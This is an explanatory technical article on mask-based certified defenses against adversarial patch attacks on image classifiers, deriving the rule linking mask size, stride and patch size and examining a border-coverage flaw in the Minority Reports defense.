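# Mask covering in certified defenses against adversarial patches

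## Patch attacks, occluded predictions and certificates

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image in which an attacker may set every pixel to any value to make an image classifier return a wrong label. A physical patch is typically a sticker. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin et al., 2023), a survey written with autonomous vehicles in mind, gives the example of a stop sign with stickers that make a classifier read it as "speed limit 45".

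One family of defenses classifies the image many times, each time with a different block of pixels hidden. If the blocks have the right size and spacing, at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker put it. The security proofs of these defenses depend on this coverage. If a patch can be placed where no single block hides all of it, the proofs fail, however good the classifier is.

### The attacker

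The standard threat model gives the attacker a lot of freedom. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes one square patch anywhere on the image, with arbitrary content, made by an attacker who knows the whole defense, including the model's parameters. The defender chooses a patch bound p, the largest patch side in pixels for which the guarantee should hold. Pixels outside the patch stay unchanged, so the threat model excludes the shadow that a real sticker casts on the rest of a sign.

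A patch attacker changes few of an image's pixels but can change them by any amount. In the older setting for adversarial examples, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, showed that small patches can fool an undefended classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits 28 pixels on a side. They searched for the most damaging content at every patch position, aiming for a label that the classifier had rated among the least likely. A 4×4 patch succeeded on 19% of the images, a 6×6 patch on 45% and an 8×8 patch on 80%. A 6×6 patch covers about 5% of the image, and on the images where it succeeded, it worked from 41 positions on average.

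The first defenses relied on heuristics, such as painting over suspicious-looking regions or smoothing away sharp detail. Chiang and colleagues (2020) broke two of them with attacks tailored to each defense. This led researchers to want proofs, since a defense that has survived every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one.

### Full and partial covering

A mask is an m × m block of pixels that the defense overwrites with a fixed value, such as grey, before classifying the image. A patch is fully covered when a single mask contains all of its pixels.

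Take a clean image x and a patched version x′. The two differ only inside the patch. Put a mask M over both of them, and if M fully covers the patch, the difference disappears:

M(x′) = M(x), and therefore F(M(x′)) = F(M(x)),

where F is the classifier. The classifier gets the same input in both cases, pixel for pixel, so it returns the same label. The label it gives to an image with one mask applied is a masked prediction, and over this particular one the attacker has no influence at all. Nothing in the argument depends on how the classifier works inside or on what the attacker knows about it. It does depend on the fixed fill value. A fill computed from the whole image, say its average colour, would let the patch leak back in.

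If a mask hides only part of the patch, the attacker still controls at least one visible pixel, and the masked attacked image differs from the masked clean image. In practice, hiding most of a patch often does restore the right label. McCoyd and colleagues show an attacked digit for which this happened at a ring of mask positions around those that covered the patch fully. A proof cannot rely on this, because an attacker can design the patch so that the part left visible causes the wrong prediction. McCoyd and colleagues therefore make the worst-case assumption that the attacker completely controls every prediction in which any of the patch still shows. The later masking defenses reason the same way.

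If the defender knew where the patch was, one mask could cover it. Since the location is unknown, the defender has to try many masks. A 24×24 mask fits on a 224×224 image in about 40,000 positions, and trying them all would require running the classifier once for each. The defender therefore moves the mask in steps of more than one pixel, but then it is no longer obvious that at least one mask will cover the patch wherever it is.

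A small drawing, which follows an example in *PatchCleanser*, shows what can happen. Picture an image with only one dimension, a row of n = 6 pixels numbered 0 to 5, and let the patch bound be p = 2. The masks have side m = 3. The stride, the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks, is s = 2. The first mask hides pixels 0–2 and the second hides pixels 2–4. A third would start at pixel 4 and run off the end of the row, so it moves back one place and hides pixels 3–5. That makes k = 3 masks per axis. A two-pixel patch can lie in five places:

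| Patch on pixels | Masks that fully cover it |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | first |
| 1–2 | first |
| 2–3 | second |
| 3–4 | second and third |
| 4–5 | third |

The three masks account for every possible patch position, so they form a covering mask set, a set in which each allowed patch has at least one mask that fully covers it. Xiang and colleagues call this "R-covering", where R is the set of allowed patch regions. The masks also cover any smaller patch, because it always fits inside a two-pixel stretch that one of them covers.

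If the masks shrink to m = 2 and the stride stays the same, they hide pixels 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5. Every pixel of the row is under some mask, but no single mask covers a patch on pixels 1–2. Covering every pixel is easily confused with covering every possible patch. An exact rule, with a short proof, gives the mask side required for a given stride and patch bound.

In a real n × n image, the same positions apply to both rows and columns, giving a grid of k × k masks. The toy example becomes a 6×6 image with nine 3×3 masks.

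### The simplest certificate

A certificate is a proof, for one image and one patch bound, that no attack within the threat model can cause a particular bad outcome. Patch defenses offer two kinds. Certified detection guarantees that no allowed patch can produce a wrong label without raising an alert. Certified recovery guarantees that the defense still returns the correct label under any allowed patch, with no alert or abstention.

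Detection is the easier of the two. Let the defense apply every mask in turn and collect the masked predictions. If they all agree, it outputs the common label; if any two differ, it raises an alert. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. The masks form a covering mask set, so whatever allowed patch the attacker adds, some mask fully covers it.
2. The classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask in the set. This condition is one-mask correctness.
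3. Under the mask that covers the patch, the patched image is identical to the masked clean image, so at least one masked prediction is correct. A wrong label under any other mask disagrees with it and sets off the alert. If there is no wrong label, the output is correct.

In the six-pixel example, suppose the clean row shows a dog and the classifier labels it "dog" under all three masks. The attacker puts a patch on pixels 1–2. The first mask covers the patch, so the prediction under that mask is still "dog". The attacker may change the other two predictions to "cat", but then the predictions disagree and the defense raises an alert. If both stay "dog", the defense returns the correct label.

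Suppose instead that the classifier had labelled the clean row "cat" under the first mask, perhaps because that mask hides the dog's head. The attacker then only has to change the other two predictions to "cat". Because all three predictions agree on the wrong label, the defense raises no alert. One such mistake on the clean image is enough to prevent certification.

Published detectors vary this method slightly. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) outputs the ordinary prediction on the unmasked image and uses the masked predictions only to check it. This makes no essential difference, because an output that equals every masked prediction also equals the one that the patch could not affect. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) ignores masked predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold, to reduce false alarms. Its certificate therefore requires every masked prediction on the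 clean image to be confident as well as correct.

A definition of certified detection must also specify which label the prediction on a patched image should match. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the label that the defense gives to the clean image, whether or not that label is true. An image that gets the same wrong label under every mask can therefore satisfy the definition. McCoyd and colleagues call an image "certified safe" if no patch can change its label unnoticed, and "certified accurate" if that label is also correct.

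### Geometry and classifier

Steps 1 and 2 are different kinds of fact. Covering depends only on n, p, m and s, so it holds for every image or for none. The defender can check it by hand before choosing a classifier, and retraining the network does not affect it.

One-mask correctness is a property of a particular classifier on a particular image, and the only way to establish it is to run the k × k masked predictions. It can fail because the network may misclassify an image once a grey square is added, or because a mask hides the only feature that identifies the object. Training on partly hidden images helps with the first problem. McCoyd and colleagues trained their networks this way and found the defense "extremely ineffective" without it.

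Mask coverage and the classifier's predictions can also fail separately. If the classifier errs on an image under some mask, only that image loses its certificate. But if the masks fail to cover some possible patch location, every certificate is invalid, including those for images that passed all the checks on the classifier. The certification procedure in *PatchCleanser* therefore rejects any mask set that is not covering before it checks the predictions.

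The check on predictions needs the true label, so it works only on labelled images. Researchers run it over a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of images for which they can prove the guarantee. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls every partly covered prediction, which real attackers seldom do. McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many of their uncertified images are secure.

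Huang and colleagues point out that certified accuracy gives only statistical information about a new, unlabeled image. If new images resemble the test set, it estimates the probability that a random one will withstand every allowed patch. They also use it to indicate how far to trust a prediction that has passed the check, which is doubtful under attack. An attacker could patch every incoming image, triggering alerts on the certified ones and, in the worst case, causing undetected errors on all the rest. Every label that passed the check would then be wrong, even though the certified accuracy was still correct.

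### Detection and recovery

The weakness of detection is that an attacker can always trigger an alert. Xiang and colleagues note in their survey that a patch that fails to fool the system can still force it to abstain on every image. Whether that matters depends on the fallback when the system abstains. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver, but a fully autonomous car has no driver. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still lists frequent use of the fallback as the drawback of certified detection.

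Clean images can also trigger alerts. Under the strict rule of unanimity, a clean image gets a correct label and no alert exactly when it has one-mask correctness, and therefore a certificate. Every other clean image raises a false alarm or gets a wrong label. Published clean accuracy can leave out these false alarms. Huang and colleagues report 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, but they count a label as correct even if a warning comes with it. Their certified accuracy is 69.4% in the results table and 67.1% in the abstract, so between 12 and 15 of every hundred clean images get the right label with a false warning. The survey calls this way of counting flawed and names three defenses whose reported clean accuracy ignored false alerts.

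A recovery defense must output the correct label and cannot raise an alert instead. The three-step argument is not enough for this, because it shows that one masked prediction is correct but not which one. A majority vote does not identify it either, since the attacker in the six-pixel example controls two of the three predictions and wins the vote. PatchCleanser resolves the disagreement with a second round of masks. Its certificate therefore requires the classifier to be correct under every pair of masks, a condition that fewer images meet.

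Huang and colleagues argue that detection is a more sensible goal than recovery, partly because a patch may hide the object that the classifier should recognise, leaving nothing to recover. That is true, but it favours detection less than it seems to, because a mask that covers such a patch also hides the object. The classifier will then probably mislabel the clean image under that mask, in which case the image has no detection certificate either.

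In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues compared detection with recovery by running a defense of each kind on ImageNet, with the same masks and against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The detector, their own version of Minority Reports, reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% at its most cautious setting, while PatchCleanser, the recovery defense, reached about 60%. They warn that the two numbers measure different guarantees. The gap also depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. When the detector was adjusted so that both defenses had a clean accuracy of around 84%, it too certified only about 60% of the images.

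## The rule linking mask size, stride and patch size

Detection and recovery both need a covering mask set, and one short formula decides whether a grid of masks is one. Masks of side m, placed at stride s, cover every patch up to side

p = m − s + 1.

So a defender who wants to cover patches of side p at stride s needs masks of side at least

m = p + s − 1.

Xiang and colleagues prove this in *PatchCleanser*, and later defenses have reused the formula. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) use it unchanged in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

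A mask exactly as large as the patch covers it only if both start at the same pixel. With a stride of s, the nearest mask to the left may start up to s − 1 pixels before the patch. The mask therefore needs s − 1 extra pixels to reach the far end of the patch.

### One mask and one patch

Take a single row of n pixels, numbered 0 to n − 1. A mask that starts at pixel a hides pixels a to a + m − 1, and a patch that starts at pixel u occupies pixels u to u + p − 1. The mask fully covers the patch if the patch starts no earlier than the mask and ends no later. That comes to

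a ≤ u ≤ a + m − p.

A mask of width m covers a patch of width p in m − p + 1 neighbouring starting positions. A three-pixel mask covers a two-pixel patch in two positions, and a ten-pixel mask covers it in nine. The covering lemma and the number of masks both follow from this count.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition for the centre of the patch, which must lie at least half a patch width from both ends of the mask. It gives the length of the resulting interval as m − p, but in a row of pixels, an interval of that length contains m − p + 1 starting positions for the patch. When m = p, for example, the length is zero, but the mask still covers the patch in one position.

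### The covering lemma

If the masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, the first covers pixels 0 to m − 1 and the second covers pixels s to s + m − 1. A patch of side p = m − s + 1 that starts at pixel s − 1 ends at pixel m − 1, the last pixel the first mask covers. A patch of this size therefore extends past the first mask only if it starts at pixel s or later. The second mask begins at pixel s, so it covers the patch once the first mask no longer does.

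Xiang and colleagues stop there, because every other pair of neighbouring masks looks the same. To prove the rule for the whole row, let u be the first pixel of a patch placed anywhere in the row, and let a be the first pixel of the rightmost mask that starts at or before u.

- If another mask follows, it starts after u but at most s pixels after a. So u is at most a + s − 1, and the patch ends no later than pixel a + s − 1 + p − 1 = a + m − 1. That is the last pixel the chosen mask hides.
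- If no mask follows, the chosen mask is the last in the row and reaches the row's end. The patch cannot extend past that point either.

In both cases the chosen mask covers the patch.

The bound is also exact. If the patch is one pixel longer, with side m − s + 2, and starts at pixel s − 1, it ends at pixel m. The left mask ends at pixel m − 1, so it misses the patch's last pixel. The right mask starts at pixel s, so it misses the patch's first pixel. All the other masks start later and miss that pixel too, so no mask covers the whole patch.

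The masks miss this patch by only a single pixel on either side, but a certificate cannot rely on partial covering.

This is why masks of side 2 at stride 2 missed the patch on pixels 1–2 of the six-pixel row. The formula gives p = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for those masks, so a two-pixel patch is one pixel too long, and no single mask covers it when it starts at pixel s − 1 = 1.

A mask one pixel smaller than p + s − 1 normally invalidates every certificate, whereas a mask one pixel larger only hides slightly more of the image than it has to.

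The converse normally holds, but it can fail on a short row because it needs two neighbouring masks that start s pixels apart, and there may be none. For example, in a row of six pixels with m = 4 and s = 3, a mask starting at pixel 3 would run off the end, so the masks start at pixels 0 and 2. These two masks cover every three-pixel patch, although the formula guarantees coverage only for patches of up to two pixels.

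If masks of width m stay inside the row and reach both of its ends, they cover every patch of side p exactly when neighbouring masks start at most m − p + 1 apart.

### The last mask

Steps of s pixels rarely finish exactly at the end of the row. Xiang and colleagues therefore add a mask that starts at pixel n − m, flush with the edge. The full list of starting points is

0, s, 2s, …, ⌊(n − m)/s⌋ · s, and n − m,

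where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If s divides n − m, the last two entries are the same mask, which counts once.

Their paper gives two layouts for the six-pixel row with p = 2:

| Mask side m | Stride s | Masks start at pixels | Masks per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 3 |

The stride-1 and stride-2 examples both satisfy m = p + s − 1, where m is the mask size, p is the patch size and s is the stride. At stride 1, masks placed at regular steps reach the edge of the image. At stride 2, they stop short of it, so the row needs an extra mask at pixel 3, flush with the edge.

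The last mask can instead hang over the edge of the image, which Lyu and colleagues permit. Sliding it back until it is flush with the edge still covers every patch the overhanging mask covered, because any such patch lies between the overhanging mask's start and the edge, and the flush mask hides that whole stretch. The flush mask also hides more of the image, which may make the classifier's task a little harder.

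### Two dimensions

A square mask fully covers a square patch exactly when it covers all of the patch's rows and columns. The k × k grid contains every combination of a row start and a column start, so for any given patch it includes a mask whose row start works vertically and whose column start works horizontally.

In the 6×6 toy image with 3×3 masks, a 2×2 patch might occupy rows 1–2 and columns 2–3. The masks on rows 0–2 cover it vertically and the masks on columns 2–4 cover it horizontally, so the mask on rows 0–2 and columns 2–4 hides the whole patch.

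Xiang and colleagues apply the formula to each axis separately, so the image, patch and masks need not be square. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which defends classifiers that give an image several labels, accordingly uses a separate stride and mask side for each axis.

*MRCert* (2026) expresses full coverage as an entry-by-entry product of two matrices. The first has ones where the patch is and zeros elsewhere, and the second has zeros where the mask is and ones elsewhere. The mask fully covers the patch if every entry of the product is zero.

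A program can run this test for every patch position, which guards against off-by-one errors in the code that places the masks. For 36 masks and a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, this takes at most about 1.3 million comparisons between a mask and a patch, and the program doesn't need to run the classifier.

### The number of masks

Xiang and colleagues give the number of masks per axis as

k = ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1,

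where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first mask starts at pixel 0 and the last at pixel n − m. Crossing that distance in steps of at most s pixels takes ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ steps, and there is one more mask than there are steps. Putting in m = p + s − 1 gives

k = ⌈(n − p − s + 1)/s⌉ + 1 = ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉.

A patch of side p has n − p + 1 possible starting positions along the row, and each mask covers s of them. In the toy row, a two-pixel patch has five positions, so the row needs five masks at stride 1 and three at stride 2. The 6×6 image needs 25 masks at stride 1 and nine at stride 2.

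Saxena and colleagues work at two image sizes, and the formula fits both:

| Image side n | Patch bound p | Stride s | Mask side p + s − 1 | Masks per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 9 | ⌈28/5⌉ = 6 |
| 128 | 20 | 19 | 38 | ⌈109/19⌉ = 6 |

In each case the mask is nearly twice as long as the patch. On the smaller images, each mask hides 81 pixels so that at least one mask is guaranteed to cover the 25-pixel patch. Masks of side 5 at stride 1 would hide only 25 pixels each, but the defense would need 784 of them instead of 36.

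Large masks are a serious problem on traffic signs, where a small symbol in the middle decides the class. An ordinarily trained network on the 32-pixel images misread about 3% of the signs when a single mask lay at the border, but 50% to 59% when it was one of the four masks over the centre. Although the masks covered every allowed patch, PatchCleanser could certify recovery for only 1.7% of the test images. After Saxena and colleagues trained the same network on signs covered by pairs of these masks, that share rose to 53.5% with the same mask size, stride and patch size.

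### Why no layout needs fewer masks

No arrangement of masks of the same size can cover every patch with fewer masks than the grid Xiang and colleagues use, even if the rows are staggered like bricks. They prove that their grid covers every patch, which leaves open whether a smaller set would also work. The proof that it would not is short, but it does not come from any of the papers named here.

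For a mask of side m and a patch of side p, the largest stride that the covering lemma allows is s = m − p + 1. Two patches on the same row whose starting points are s pixels apart together span p + s = m + 1 pixels, which is one pixel wider than a mask, so no single mask covers both.

If we place patches at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, for as long as they fit on the row, we get ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉ patches. No mask can cover two of them, so the row needs at least that many masks, which is the number k that the regular layout uses.

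In two dimensions, using the same positions for rows and columns gives k² patches, and any two of them start at least s pixels apart on at least one axis. A mask containing both would have to be at least m + 1 pixels long on that axis. The k² patches therefore need k² different masks, and the grid has exactly that many masks.

The nine patches are the 2×2 blocks that tile the 6×6 toy image. No 3×3 mask contains two of them, so covering all nine requires at least nine masks.

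The bound holds wherever the masks are placed, even if they overlap, are unevenly spaced or extend past the edge, so staggering them does not reduce the number needed. It also holds for masks of any shape that fits inside an m × m square. However, it applies only to masks of a given size, and a defender can always use fewer masks by making them larger.

Dividing the number of patch positions by the number each mask covers gives a weaker lower bound. In the toy image, a 2×2 patch has 25 positions and a 3×3 mask covers four of them, which proves only that the image needs at least seven masks. Lyu and colleagues also bound the number of masks by comparing areas, but their figure differs because they let the patch's centre lie anywhere in the image.

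A grid at the largest allowed stride therefore needs all of its masks. Removing even the top left mask, which usually hides only background, would leave at least one patch position uncovered and invalidate every certificate.

### A full-size example

Image classifiers often take inputs of 224×224 pixels. A patch of 32×32 pixels covers about 2% of such an image. Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks by default, six per axis, and the smallest stride that keeps to this budget is 33. The rest follows:

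- The mask side is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64.
- The last mask starts at pixel 224 − 64 = 160.
- The starting points on each axis are 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160.
- The count is ⌈160/33⌉ + 1 = 6 per axis. Counting patch positions gives the same result, ⌈193/33⌉ = 6.

The patch has 193 possible starting positions per axis. Six masks that cover 33 positions each could cover 198, which is five more than needed, so the last two masks both cover five of the positions.

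If the attacker's patch is 33 pixels wide instead of 32, no mask fully covers it when it starts at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131. In two dimensions, a 33×33 patch has 36,864 possible positions, and the masks fail to cover 1,520 of them, or about 4%. An attacker who knows the defense can choose one of those positions.

The same 36 masks can cover this larger patch if they move slightly. With starting points at 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160, the masks are spaced 32 pixels apart, so masks of side 64 cover every patch up to side 33. On the larger traffic-sign images, reducing the stride from 19 to 18 would likewise let six masks of side 38 per axis cover 21×21 patches rather than 20×20. But the masks would hide different pixels, so the classifier's predictions would need checking again.

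At stride 1, the masks only need to be as large as the patch (m = 32), but 193 positions per axis require 193² = 37,249 masks. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an undefended vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, at about 192 images per second. At that speed, 36 masked predictions for one photograph take about a fifth of a second, and 37,249 take more than three minutes. Their defense uses stride 1 by default, but it can apply the masks to a much smaller grid of features inside the network.

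Other strides lie between these extremes or beyond them. For the same image and patch, the formula gives:

| Stride s | Mask side m | Masks per axis | Masks in all | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 193 | 37,249 | 2% |
| 17 | 48 | 12 | 144 | 5% |
| 33 | 64 | 6 | 36 | 8% |
| 65 | 96 | 3 | 9 | 18% |
| 193 | 224 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last row is a perfectly valid covering mask set. Its one mask hides every possible patch, along with the rest of the picture.

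Increasing the stride from 1 to 17 makes the mask 50% longer and removes more than 99% of the masks. Increasing it further saves far fewer predictions and hides much more of the image.

### Covering each patch several times

Some defenses want more than one mask over every patch. Minority Reports, for example, looks for a cluster of nine predictions that the attacker cannot influence. The number of masks that fully cover a given patch is its coverage count, and it follows from the same inequality as before, this time solved for the mask:

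u − (m − p) ≤ a ≤ u.

A mask covers the patch at pixel u if it starts in this window, which is m − p + 1 pixels long. The masks start every s pixels. If the window is exactly c times as long as the stride, it always contains exactly c starting points, wherever the patch lies. Setting m − p + 1 = cs gives

m = p + cs − 1.

Each patch then has c covering masks per axis and c² in the plane, since every suitable row start combines with every suitable column start. With c = 1, the formula is the original rule. It is again exact, since with masks one pixel smaller some patches would have only c − 1 covering masks per axis.

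All of this holds away from the edges of the image. Fewer masks cover a patch near an edge, and only one covers a patch in the top left corner, whatever the value of c.

McCoyd and colleagues defend 28×28 images against 5×5 patches with 7×7 masks at stride 1. Here m − p + 1 = 3, so c = 3 and nine of the grid's 22 × 22 = 484 masks cover a typical patch.

For larger strides, they propose masks of side p + 3s. They reason that a side of p + 2s gives nine covering masks if the patch lines up with the grid, and they add one more stride for patches that do not. The general formula gives p + 3s − 1, one pixel less. In their example, with a 10×10 patch and a stride of 2, they use masks of side 16, while 15 would be enough. The extra pixel is harmless and gives some patches four covering masks on an axis instead of three.

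Covering a patch with several masks instead of one requires either more predictions or larger masks that hide more of the image. On the 224-pixel image with 32×32 patches and masks of side 64, going from one covering mask per axis to three requires cutting the stride from 33 to 11, which increases the grid from 36 masks to 256. Keeping the stride at 33 would avoid the extra predictions, but each mask would have to be 130 pixels wide and would hide a third of the image.

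## Minority Reports: nine masks over every patch

Using a mask grid to detect patches goes back to Minority Reports, a defense McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020, a year before *PatchCleanser*. Its masks are two pixels longer than the patch bound and move one pixel at a time, so nine masks fully cover a typical patch.

One covering mask is enough for a detection certificate, but requiring every prediction to agree raises many false alarms. On a 28×28 image the defense makes 484 predictions, and a single mistake would trigger an alert on a clean image. McCoyd and colleagues therefore combine neighbouring predictions into votes and compare the votes. The proof requires at least one vote to rest entirely on predictions that the attacker cannot influence, so they want a whole block of masks to cover the patch.

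### From predictions to votes

For MNIST, "Minority Reports" uses n = 28, p = 5, m = 7 and s = 1. The masks start at pixels 0 to 21 on each axis, giving a 22 × 22 prediction grid. Each entry holds the classifier's confidence in every label under one mask. If a patch occupies pixels 10–14 on both axes, the masks that start at pixel 8, 9 or 10 on each axis cover it. Their predictions form a 3 × 3 block in the grid. On an attacked image, this block still holds the original predictions even if the attacker has changed all the others. McCoyd and colleagues call it a cluster of minority predictions.

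The defense doesn't know where the block is, so it examines every 3×3 block in the grid. There are 20 × 20 of them, and each one supplies a cell of a second grid, the voting grid. A cell turns its nine predictions into a vote as follows:

1. For each label, drop the lowest of the nine confidence scores and average the other eight.
2. Pick the label with the highest average.
3. If that average exceeds a threshold τ, vote for the label. Otherwise abstain.

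If all the votes are for the same label, the defense returns that label. If two cells vote for different labels, it raises an alert. Abstentions don't affect the outcome.

Dropping the lowest score lets a cell ignore one mistake. Suppose the image shows a 7, and the classifier gives "7" a score of 1 under eight of the masks but a score of 0 under the ninth, where it predicts "1" instead. The cell drops the 0, so the average is 1, as if the classifier had made no mistake. With two such mistakes, the average falls to 7/8, or 0.875. At a threshold of 0.8 the cell still votes for "7", and at 0.9 it abstains.

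Covering every patch with nine masks helps on clean images but does not strengthen the guarantee itself. The defense can ignore isolated mistakes that would make a single-coverage detector raise a false alarm and fail to certify the image.

An image gets a certificate if all 400 cells vote for the same label and none abstains. The argument is that wherever the patch lies, some cell uses only masks that fully cover the patch, so the patch cannot change that cell's vote. The attacker may change the other 399 votes, but any vote for another label disagrees with the unchanged vote and raises the alert.

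A single abstention on the clean image is enough to lose the certificate, because the attacker could put the patch where it affects every cell except the abstaining one. That cell would still abstain while all the others voted for the wrong label.

### Patches near the border

The proof assumes that every patch has a safe cell, but this is false for patches near the border. Along one axis, a cell uses three masks that start at neighbouring pixels i, i + 1 and i + 2. The only pixels that all three hide are the five from i + 2 to i + 6. The patch is also five pixels long, so each cell is safe from a patch in exactly one position.

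A 5×5 patch has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions on a 28×28 image, but the voting grid has only 400 cells. The other 176 positions have no safe cell. They are the positions less than two pixels from an edge, where fewer than nine masks cover the patch:

| Position of the patch | Masks that fully cover it | Number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| In a corner | 1 | 4 |
| Touching one edge, one pixel from another | 2 | 8 |
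| Touching one edge, at least two pixels from the others | 3 | 80 |
| One pixel from two edges | 4 | 4 |
| One pixel from one edge, at least two from the others | 6 | 80 |
| At least two pixels from every edge | 9 | 400 |

Xiang and colleagues noticed the problem when they programmed Minority Reports for comparison with PatchCleanser. In a note published with their code, they call the claim of a 3×3 block for every patch "unsound" and give a patch in the top left corner as the counterexample. Only the mask that starts in the same corner covers it, because every other mask leaves the corner pixel visible. (Their note works with 32-pixel images and counts 25 mask positions per axis where there are 26, but this does not affect the argument.)

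The voting rule further weakens the defense in the corner. Suppose a certified image shows a 7, and the attacker puts a patch in the corner that makes the classifier certain of "1" under every mask that leaves some of the patch visible. The corner cell then has eight predictions of "1" and one of "7". To discard isolated mistakes, the cell drops its lowest score for "1", which here is the zero from the covering mask, the only prediction the attacker could not influence. The remaining scores average 1.0, so the cell votes for "1" like all the others, and the defense returns the wrong label without an alert.

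Patches one pixel from a single edge are a milder case because six of the nine predictions in the nearest cell are still safe. The correct label can therefore average up to 6/8, or 0.75. If the threshold is below 0.75, the cell can still vote correctly and raise the alert. At a threshold of 0.9 it abstains, and the attack can go unnoticed.

A certificate is supposed to rule out an attack, and for these 176 positions it does not, although this does not amount to a working attack. In the corner cell, the eight masks that fail to cover the patch leave between 5 and 16 of its 25 pixels visible. The attacker would need those pixels to fool the classifier under all eight masks, which may well be impossible on many images.

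### Starting the masks outside the image

To fix this, Xiang and colleagues suggest starting the masks two pixels before the edge of the image. A mask that starts at pixel −2 hides pixels 0–4, and one that starts at −1 hides pixels 0–5. Together with the mask that starts at pixel 0, they give a patch at the very edge the three covering masks it needs. At the far end, the last mask must start at pixel 23, the last place where a patch can start.

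The starting points now run from −2 to 23, which makes 26 per axis and 676 predictions in all. The voting grid grows to 24 × 24 = 576 cells, one for each position of the patch, and the proof holds. This repair adds 192 predictions, an increase of about 40%. The additional masks are unlikely to affect the classifier much, because part of each lies outside the image, and those in the corners hide only 25 pixels each.

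Single coverage doesn't need this repair, because the mask flush with the edge already covers a patch at the edge. The original 484 predictions would therefore support a sound certificate if the defense dropped the voting grid and required all of them to agree.

Xiang and colleagues also published experimental code for the repaired version, but it contains a sign error. The extra masks at the top and left should start at −2s and −s, but a misplaced minus sign puts them at +2s and +s, where the grid already has masks. The bottom and right edges are correct. At the top and left, the repeated masks happen to create safe cells for some of the missing positions, but patches that start within the first s pixels still have none. In the MNIST example, that would leave 47 positions unprotected instead of 176. Deleting the minus sign protects the remaining positions.

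The same program divides the sum of the eight remaining scores by nine, so no cell can score above 8/9, or about 0.89. McCoyd and colleagues illustrate their defense with a threshold of 0.9, which no cell in this program can reach.

In ImageNet experiments, Xiang and colleagues found that voting improved the results significantly with the original, insecure mask placement. Once the masks extended past the border, so that the certificate held for every patch, voting made little difference as long as the stride stayed the same. They do not explain why. They then removed the voting grid from the simpler program they used for the comparison in *PatchCleanser*. The certified accuracy of 74.3% that they report there for Minority Reports is therefore for a detector with single coverage and no votes.

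Their objection concerns the method as the 2020 paper describes it. The paper's reported accuracies still hold if its code let masks extend past the image border. If the code kept every mask inside the image, the certificates hold only for patches at least two pixels from the edge. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, that covers about 73% of the possible patch positions, and the share of images certified for every position could be lower than reported.

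### The trade-off between false alarms and certificates

With that reservation, the results show how the threshold works. McCoyd and colleagues tested 5×5 patches on three datasets. They counted a clean image as correct only if it got the right label and no alert, so false alarms reduce their clean accuracy. Each entry gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in per cent:

| Threshold | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST |
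|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8 / 77.6 | 85.4 / 84.3 | 95.1 / 94.9 |
| Middle | 90.6 / 62.1 | 93.0 / 69.4 | 99.0 / 75.8 |
| High | 92.4 / 43.8 | 93.9 / 42.0 | 99.4 / 64.2 |

At a low threshold, almost every cell votes. A clean image then either has a unanimous grid and is certified, or triggers a false alarm, so the two accuracies are nearly equal. Raising the threshold makes uncertain cells abstain. Their votes no longer cause false alarms, but a single abstention prevents the image from being certified. At the highest threshold on CIFAR-10, nearly half of all images are labeled correctly and raise no alert but are not certified.

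McCoyd's Berkeley dissertation, *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, gives a false-positive rate of 0.2% for that setting. Clean accuracy is only 0.1 points below the undefended network's 92.5%. A user who can tolerate more alarms can move from the highest setting to the middle one, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises certified accuracy by 18.3 points.

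The defense requires training on partly hidden images. This training left the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images unchanged at 92.5% and lowered it on Fashion-MNIST from 94.1% to 93.8%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

McCoyd and colleagues compare their results with the certified defense of Chiang and colleagues from the same year, which reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Minority Reports has much higher clean accuracy. The certified figures are harder to compare, because Chiang and colleagues certify recovery, while Minority Reports certifies only detection.

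These results are from 2020 and use very small images. Later detectors certify about two thirds of ImageNet, but they still depend on agreement among the masked predictions. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe existing certified detectors as ineffective on images that the classifier mislabels or whose masked versions get different labels. They propose a masking defense, HiCert, to certify such images too.

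### Larger images and larger strides

McCoyd and colleagues call a stride of one pixel "prohibitive" at higher resolutions. For nine masks to cover every possible 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image at stride 1, each mask must be 34×34 pixels. Including masks that start outside the image, there are 195 starting points per axis, so each image needs 38,025 predictions. At 192 images a second, certifying a test set of 50,000 photographs would take about 115 days.

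A larger stride is the obvious remedy, but it requires larger masks. McCoyd and colleagues use masks of side p + 3s, one pixel more than the required p + 3s − 1.

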